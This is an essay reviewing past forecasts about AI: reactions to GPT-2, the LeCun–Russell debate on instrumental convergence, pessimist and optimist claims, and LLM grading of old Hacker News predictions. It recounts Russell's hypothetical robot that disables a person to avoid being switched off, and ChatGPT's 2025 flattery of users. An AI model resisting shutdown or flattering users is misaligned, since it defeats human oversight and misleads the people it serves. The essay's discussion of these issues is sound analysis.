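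Someone objected that GPT-2 did well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Watts replied that a machine could learn from grammar alone that the thing too large to fit is always the thing going in. His diagnosis of GPT-2 may well have been right. He didn't say whether a larger model would have the same disorder, so it would be unfair to quote him as a failed forecaster.

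A commenter called jp predicted that text alone would probably not be enough for a model to write coherently, and that such a model would eventually need more direct access to the world, for example through images. jp added, "I hope." The forecast was wrong. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT learned to write coherently from text alone, although later models also learned from images.

Other sceptics made better predictions. AISec thought that GPT-2 could beat IBM's debating program with a little extra training. A reader called AlexanderTheGrand answered that GPT-2 would "DEFINITELY just make up statistics". Four years later, this was still one of the most common complaints about ChatGPT. Another commenter wondered how soon weak students would hand in machine-written essays, and Protagoras, who had worked as a teaching assistant, answered "Really soon." The practice took almost four years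 to become common, so whether the prediction was right depends on what "soon" meant.

Two other reactions assessed GPT-2's writing and did not predict what the next model would do, though they are easy to mistake for forecasts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared GPT-2's essays to those of a C or D student who knows the topic and is running down the clock. *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Constantin, 2019) highlighted a GPT-2 news story in which unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Sarah Constantin argued that readers who skim don't notice such errors, so GPT-2 could already pass for "humans on autopilot".

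On LessWrong, someone asked whether GPT-2 should change people's estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. Four people answered. One thought it barely changed the chances for the next year but shortened longer-term estimates, because "one new weird trick" for reasoning, plus a lot of computing power, might now be enough. Another also expected AI sooner, since much human thinking might just be plausible continuation of what came before. The other two warned against trusting demonstrations and complained that outsiders couldn't examine the model. None of the four gave a year or said that size alone would be enough.

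The denials were firmer. A self-described sceptic in another discussion wrote that without "architecturally different additions" GPT-2 was just a remixing engine. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the fullest case in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He acknowledged that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways, but took its failures as evidence that purely statistical AI was a dead end.

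Alexander's 2022 reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, argued that the failures were no such evidence, because the next version of a system usually fixes many of them. He declined to bet on whether critics could still find problems in new models, since he agreed that they could. He and Marcus disagreed about how far statistical learning could go, which a list of one model's mistakes could not settle. The models of 2026 count heavily against Marcus's prediction, although by then developers had added other kinds of training to next-word prediction.

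### The robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun shared it on his Facebook page, where Stuart Russell objected and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio tried to mediate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange on LessWrong. The person who posted it there fixed typos and offered to make changes for anyone quoted, so the copy is more reliable evidence of the arguments than of the exact wording.

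Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and gain power. Russell's example was a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot can disable that person at a cost $c$. It expects $1-\varepsilon$ if it leaves the person alone and $1-c$ if it doesn't, so it disables the person whenever

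$$\varepsilon > c.$$

In Russell's version $c$ is zero, so any chance of being switched off is enough. No hatred or survival instinct is needed.

Zador in effect answered that $c$ is large because people would retaliate. LeCun thought that designers would make it large by adding a penalty for harming people, and that leaving this out would be like building cars without brakes. Richard Mallah, who sided with Russell, replied that there were too many such exceptions to write in one by one. They disagreed about whether engineers would get the penalties right or notice mistakes in time, not about the mathematics.

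Russell and LeCun each made a prediction that now looks accurate. Russell advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the system "will learn how to manipulate the human". In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and blamed the flattery partly on training that had given too much weight to their approval. LeCun expected that people would be able to train part of an autonomous system's objective by interacting with the system, much as parents teach children. Developers now do something like this when they train models on human judgments of the models' answers.

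The ChatGPT episode also fits LeCun's broader view of how society normally corrects bad incentives. His example was Facebook, which stopped maximising clicks when it saw the harm. Russell said that the same story proved his own point, because clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. OpenAI made a similar mistake and corrected it within days. That is reassuring about mistakes people can see, but Russell was worried about systems capable enough to prevent the correction.

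Two other statements by LeCun have held up less well. He expected a purpose-built defender to stop a rogue AI because, he wrote, specialised machines "always beat general ones". As a general rule this has aged badly, since general-purpose models have replaced many specialised language systems, though no such defender has faced a rogue AI. He also wrote that until there was some visible path to autonomous AI with real intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", but seven years later AI agents could do a day's skilled programming on their own.

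Bengio, who was more worried than LeCun, also thought that such machines were "not for tomorrow". Eight people spoke in the exchange, and none of them gave a date or mentioned GPT-2 or any other language model, although GPT-2 had been in the news eight months earlier. Bengio gave the only probability, suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. This figure is not LeCun's estimate of the risk.

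*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, posted later on the same forum, called the exchange historically important but expressed doubt that it had changed anyone's mind.

### Did pessimists expect AI to misunderstand people?

Russell's robot might know that its owner would rather live than have coffee, but it has no reason to care. It therefore doesn't fit a common description of what pessimists expected. Since ChatGPT, people have often said that pessimists expected AI to misunderstand what humans want, like a genie that takes a wish too literally, and that language models have proved them wrong.

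Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who bet with Hanson about ems, made a more careful argument on LessWrong in October 2023. He claimed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had thought it very hard to specify human values in a usable form, meaning something that could judge a described outcome about as well as a person would. GPT-4 could more or less do this, so Barnett thought that one part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected, and that they should admit it. He said he wasn't accusing them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values.

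Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that Barnett had misunderstood their argument. They had always assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could predict what people value. The hard part was getting it to want those things, and a model that can describe human morality doesn't show that anyone knows how to do that.

Both sides appealed to a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality. Barnett could take this to mean that the obstacle is writing the wish down. Yudkowsky later said that the essay was only about how complicated the wish is. The device has no mind, so the story isn't evidence of what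 Yudkowsky expected an intelligent machine to understand.

Other old texts are clearer, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI that is told to make people happy and does so by wiring up their brains. Bostrom wrote that the AI might well understand that its programmers hadn't meant this, but that its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what they meant. A prominent pessimist held this position eight years before ChatGPT, which is enough to reject the popular accusation that pessimists expected AI to misunderstand what people meant, at least as a description of the movement's main writers. Some of their readers may have expected that.

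The old texts don't refute Barnett's version. Russell wrote in the 2019 exchange that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine, the sort of difficulty Barnett meant. A language model's judgments are a much better attempt at this than anything available in 2007, and companies already use one model's judgments to train another. But those judgments would have to remain reliable when a more capable system was being strongly optimized to score well on them. A much weaker version of that pressure led to ChatGPT's flattery. Barnett was right that part of the task had become easier, but the old texts don't show how large that part was.

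### Optimists who expected AI soon

Another common claim is that optimists were calm because they thought capable AI was far away. Hanson's "centuries" and LeCun's remark about angels support this. The typical researcher in the 2016 survey, who thought human-level AI was decades away and disaster was unlikely, also fits.

In August and September 2019, however, AI Impacts interviewed four people who were relatively optimistic about safety, and not all of them shared this view. Rohin Shah, then at Russell's centre in Berkeley, thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra effort from people worried about the long term. He was optimistic because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to fix problems as they appeared. He also saw roughly a 50% chance of human-level AI within two decades, so he would have had no reason to be astonished by the models of 2026.

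Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the safety problem on paper in advance, even for systems built much like those of 2019. If they didn't, he thought there would be several later chances to avoid disaster. Adam Gleave, also at Berkeley, put about 10% on the problem being as hard as MIRI believed and 20 to 30% on it getting solved almost regardless of what anyone did. He thought safety work could make a difference in the remaining cases. Of the four, only Hanson based much of his case on timing. He thought it was too early to spend a lot on AI risk, because people would know more later.

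AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, and three of the four worked on AI safety, so their views are weak evidence about optimists in general. But they show that the claim isn't true of all optimists, since an optimist could expect human-level AI by 2040 and still think it would probably go well.

Pessimists did not foresee the pace either. Yudkowsky wrote in a later discussion that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented to Hanson. In October 2017, a few days before the news about AlphaGo Zero, he published an essay on MIRI's site about when advanced AI might arrive. He gave no date, but argued that there would be no "fire alarm", meaning an event after which everyone would agree that advanced AI was close, and that most experts would go on calling it decades away until very shortly before it arrived.

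The dismissals of GPT-2 as nothing special fit that prediction well. The reaction to ChatGPT fits it less well, because within a year of its release surveyed researchers had moved their predicted dates for human-level AI much earlier.

The essay also records a much more precise forecast by someone else. Yudkowsky had asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, on which the best programs then scored 50 or 60%. GPT-2 scored about 70% around the time the two years ran out, so the researcher was right. By the end of 2019, another language model had reached about 90%.

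## Finding and grading old records since 2020

In 2021, the reader who checked Yudkowsky's memory of the AlphaGo forecasts had to look them up by hand. By late 2025, a language model could go through a month of old discussions in about an hour. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes doing this for Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had ChatGPT grade the people who had commented on 930 articles, the thirty on each day's front page in December 2015.

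Another language model wrote most of the program in about three hours. For each article, the program downloaded the text and comments and combined them into one prompt. It then used ChatGPT to summarise the discussion, find out what happened next, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, grade individual commenters, and score from 0 to 10 how interesting the thread was in retrospect. The 930 queries cost about $58 in total.

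Karpathy used a whole month of front pages, so he didn't pick threads based on how they had turned out, which is an advantage over most collections of old predictions. But ChatGPT selected which comments to grade within each thread, and it did so with the benefit of hindsight.

### The thread on OpenAI's launch

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, and the launch thread on Hacker News drew 376 comments. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025) gives the thread the top interest score of 10. ChatGPT wrote that the promise of an open non-profit that would share its patents "now reads almost like an alternate timeline", and contrasted that promise with a "capped-profit" company that had a large corporate partner and kept its best models closed.

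The contrast is broadly fair, but OpenAI had replaced its capped-profit structure in October 2025, about six weeks before the experiment. The grader's account was slightly out of date, even though it could search the web.

The summary also oversimplifies the original promise. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced, on the day of the launch, OpenAI's statement that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Anyone who predicted in 2015 that OpenAI would hold back some of its work could have got the idea from the word "safely". A grader who remembers only the promise of openness would give that person too much credit for foresight.

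Two other remarks from the time show how wording affects whether a prediction can be graded. In an interview about OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. That was specific enough to check, and it was wrong by 2020, when OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers. On another forum, someone wrote in response to the launch that the variance of outcomes over the next few decades "just went way up". No later event could have contradicted this, although it sounds wise after ChatGPT.

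### What the grader rewarded

In the Hacker News discussion of the project, several people compared the grades with the original comments. The user jasonthorsness also shared a tool for replaying old threads.

| Subject | What the commenter wrote | Grade | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarf Fortress, a computer game | Players have to learn what makes it crash | A | Describes the game as it was |
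| The B-29 bomber | How American commanders used it in the Second World War | A | History |
| Swift, a programming language | Would love to see it on servers, where it "could become" a rival to JavaScript | C− | More a hope than a forecast |
| Product Hunt, a site for new products | Disliked it and found it an echo chamber | B− | ChatGPT added a view about how long the site would last |
| Encrypted web pages | Doubted that every site needed them, then added that replies had raised good points | F | The commenter had already given some ground |
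| Oculus and Pebble, two hardware companies | Oculus would probably do better in the long run | "Most prescient" | None: a real forecast, and correct |

Karpathy agreed that the model was too willing to grade comments that were just good or bad in general. He had also noticed that it recognised many usernames and seemed slightly biased by who the users were. The science fiction author Charles Stross, who wrote the comment about the bomber, came fourth in the overall ranking based on four grades.

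That ranking has a further problem. Karpathy, in *Hall of Fame*, orders people by what he calls an "imdb-style" average, after the film site. The published scores fit a formula that adds three imaginary grades of about 3.07, or roughly a B, to each person's real ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of grades} + 3 \times 3.07}{n + 3}$$

Here $n$ is the number of grades the person received, and an A counts as 4 and an A− as 3.7. The formula sensibly stops one lucky comment from winning. But someone with straight As in three threads gets about 3.5, while someone who averages A− over 41 threads gets about 3.7 and ranks higher. The formula favors people who comment often and doesn't adjust for how hard their subjects were to predict.

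Many of the subjects were easy to predict. One user who ranked about 250th attributed the result mostly to "status quo bias". For example, the user had said that visual programming languages would not succeed. Another was surprised to appear in the ranking at all after trying for years not to make predictions.

The ranking also provides very little information about AI, because the top two people earned most of their 66 grades for comments on programming languages and computer security. One of the few AI comments by the top-ranked commenters received a B. Judging by ChatGPT's summary, the commenter said that an automatic method was not yet as powerful as humans in 2015, and ChatGPT noted that later systems had closed the gap. The comment seems to have correctly described the situation at the time, though a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of slow progress.

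### Hiding the outcome

Having a model pick out the predictions without telling it what happened is an obvious improvement, but the model has often already learned the outcome from its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model whether Amazon's capital spending went up or down in the third quarter of 2020. The prompt gave only the company and the date, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model assigned a probability of about 97% to "up". Spending had risen from 5.5% of Amazon's assets to 9%.

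They measured this kind of recall by adding the probabilities of the two definite answers:

$$\text{lookahead propensity} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

The value is near 1 when the model's output indicates knowledge of the outcome and near 0 when it indicates no recall. The same check would work for old comments about AI. For example, someone can ask a model who won the match before using it to judge a remark about Go from early 2016.

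Removing names isn't enough to take away a model's unfair advantage. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests models on dated decisions such as what to trade in September 2008, cites earlier work in which models kept that advantage after the researchers had disguised the companies. *HindsightBench* audited 15 models from seven vendors, and checking a mid-priced one cost $19 to $30, so anyone with the budget to grade 930 threads can also test the grader first. Both studies concern financial decisions, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on old forum comments, where a model might recognise a famous remark even more easily.

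Splitting up the work should help reduce hindsight bias. A model can copy out every sentence about the future word for word, without judging any, and a person can then write the scoring rules before anybody looks up the answers. Researchers could also measure the remaining bias by adapting Fischhoff's 1975 design. They would tell one copy of the model that an event had happened and another that it hadn't, then have both rate how clearly an old comment had predicted the event. Any consistent gap between the ratings would be due to hindsight.

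### "I don't think there will be any more AI winters"

A user called Tossrock asked in the Hacker News discussion where to collect a prize for a comment from 2015. One sentence of that comment makes a good test: "I don't think there will be any more AI winters." An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse, as they did in the 1970s and again around 1990.

This is clearly a forecast even without the username and the later argument, so a model that extracts claims should keep it. But it has no probability or deadline. Another user, xpe, objected that nobody can write proper resolution criteria for a claim that extends forever. A new AI winter could disprove Tossrock's claim, but no number of good years could confirm it.

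To score it anyway, a grader has to supply the missing terms, and should do so before checking the outcome. Suppose the grader defines a winter as a drop of at least 50% in private AI investment that lasts two years, sets the deadline at the end of 2025, and takes "I don't think" to mean a 25% chance of a winter. No such winter happened, so the Brier score is (0.25 − 0)², or about 0.06.

That looks impressive until one compares it with a forecast from somebody who knew only the history. Two winters in the sixty years or so before 2015 is one every thirty years. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

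$$1 - e^{-10/30} \approx 28\%,$$

which would have scored 0.08. On this reading Tossrock was right but did barely better than a crude historical average. The comment would deserve more credit if most people in the thread had expected another winter, and several users suggested weighting grades in this way. One proposed that a lone correct comment against fifty should count for far more than agreement with a correct majority.

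A second person should then grade the comment separately, because the first grader's choices affect the score so much. If "I don't think" means a 10% chance, for example, the score falls to 0.01. People in the discussion disagreed even on the basic verdict. Tossrock thought the comment had come true, xpe thought it was untestable, and someone else argued that its reasoning had failed because the companies investing in AI were no longer getting back more value than they put in. The fairest table entry would be "no deadline", with the provisional score and its assumptions beside it.

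The table also needs a row for everything nobody could score. If six of the 376 comments on OpenAI's launch had made clear forecasts and five of those had come true, reporting "83% correct" without mentioning the other 370 comments would mislead readers. One user suggested telling the model it could return an empty list, which Karpathy's prompt did not do.

### Two models are not always better than one

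Having two models grade the same claims exposes some errors, but their disagreements can be hard to interpret. In *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, kostaj (2026) had five leading models label 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false, with no explanation, and reported that the models disagreed on 67% of them.

The figure makes the models' disagreement look larger than it is. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual answer on one claim in five, at least one would differ on $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of the claims. Some of the differences were also trivial. Four models rated the claim that all almonds grow in California "false", and one rated it "misleading". Grading old predictions would cause the same problem, because "partly right" and "right but too vague" overlap at least as much as "false" and "misleading" do.

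The largest recent attempt to score one person's claims combined verdicts from two models. In March 2026, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts by Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had called GPT-2 evidence of a dead end. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims the models could check, and did best on specific technical criticisms. The models marked him down for predicting that the AI industry would crash, though one reader doubted that he had ever given a date for the crash.

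Nobody checked the results by hand. The number of claims also overstates the evidence, because a writer who complains in fifty posts that language models make things up can be counted right fifty times for the same point. Marcus began the posts in May 2022, so they show how well such a method can handle a prolific critic but not what anyone expected before 2020.

### Records that changed or disappeared

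All this grading depends on the old text surviving unchanged. Hacker News is better than most sites for this because its threads keep the same addresses for years and readers don't need an account. But its dates can mislead. Moderators sometimes give an overlooked article a second chance on the front page, and the site then shows later times for its comments, so a warning written the day before an event could appear to have been written the day after. Each comment keeps its original number, however, and the replay tool from jasonthorsness ignores the adjusted times.

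Other forums let people edit their comments. One early comment about OpenAI's launch originally included a note that its founders still didn't seem to know what they were doing. After a reader objected that this was just another way of disagreeing with them, the commenter changed the note to say that their strategy might be counterproductive. The original wording survives because the reader quoted it. Replies are often the best evidence of what an edited or deleted comment used to say.

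Organisations revise their pages too. The programmer Simon Willison used software that marks every change to compare OpenAI's descriptions of its mission year by year. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a passage about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities", and in 2020 it shortened "benefit humanity as a whole" to "benefit humanity". The 2020 version alone would not show that OpenAI had once described openness as part of its mission.

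Funders' explanations of their grants are at particular risk when the funder changes its name. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* entry, when software fetched the page for Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI in March 2026, it got Coefficient Giving's general list of funds. The server returned a success code, so a broken-link checker would not have detected the problem. The wiki had not seen the grant's text but still rated the page four out of five for credibility, based on its publisher.

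An independent copy made at the time is the best protection against these problems, because it fixes the wording and gives a latest possible date. Conn's copy does this for OpenAI's launch statement. Karpathy's program seems to have downloaded the articles as they stood in 2025, so if an article had changed, ChatGPT would have judged people's reactions against a version they had never read.

### Garfinkel's list

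Even a perfect archive can give a false impression if someone picks out the worst things in it. In June 2022, in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's dramatic and overconfident predictions. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky had begun to write that advanced AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought that readers, especially new ones, were giving this too much weight because of who had said it.

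The two oldest examples are the clearest because they have dates. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team could build an AI beyond human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither happened. The predictions were wrong about speed as well as danger, and they show that at least one leading pessimist once expected AI much too soon.

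The later examples depend more on the reader's judgment. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate had underrated computing power and data, which agrees with the main verdict of the 2023 scoring. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps, and had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use decision theory to predict how a capable AI must behave. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

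Some details in Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* don't match the original texts. Garfinkel quoted the "brain in a box in a basement" as Yudkowsky's picture of the future in the 2008 debate, but the passage comes from the live debate of 2011. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had "suggested" that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That figure came from Hanson's summary, which Yudkowsky had disputed. For the early 2010s, Garfinkel relies on Yudkowsky's later recollection that he had put the chance of doom at around 50%.

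Garfinkel expected some mistakes and gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something. After reading the replies, he wrote that he should have explained how he found the examples, and that he would add caveats to the one about coherence arguments or perhaps drop it. He had read old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier to learn the history of the field, and later used the examples that came to mind first.

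In the comments on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, someone asked why he hadn't chosen a fair sample. The question is reasonable because anyone with a long enough record will have made some bad predictions. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 200 claims and is right about 180 of them is perfectly calibrated, but a critic could still list 20 confident failures.

Garfinkel's best answer was that Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years on these early beliefs, so they are better evidence of his judgment than a bad school essay would be. This is persuasive for the predictions about nanotechnology and the small team, but less so for the arguments, because a reader first has to agree with Garfinkel that they were weak.

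### People who wrote nothing down

One critic of the post replied that anyone who works on a new subject has to accept a mixed record, and that most people have no comparable list of errors because they never made a big claim. The critic also thought hindsight makes it hard to see how badly others would have done if they had tried to work out the arguments about AI risk first.

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought this was separate from whether his probabilities were reliable. A person can be the first to notice a danger and still be wrong about whether its chance is 5% or 99%. That seems right, but a critic can't show that Yudkowsky's probabilities were worse than other people's without having theirs to compare, and most of them never published any.

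The gap is probably larger on the optimists' side. Another commenter suspected that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly don't bother to engage with him or the communities around him. People who are convinced that AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to write about it at length, while those who find the idea silly usually work on other things. Much of the detailed optimistic writing that survives therefore comes from people whom a pessimist drew into an argument, as Yudkowsky did with Hanson and Caplan.

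Optimists who spent weeks arguing about the danger of AI may be poor guides to what other optimists thought, since few people will spend that long on something they consider unlikely. The 2016 survey of AI researchers partly avoids this problem, because Grace and her colleagues didn't choose people for having commented on the danger. But most of the researchers they contacted didn't reply.
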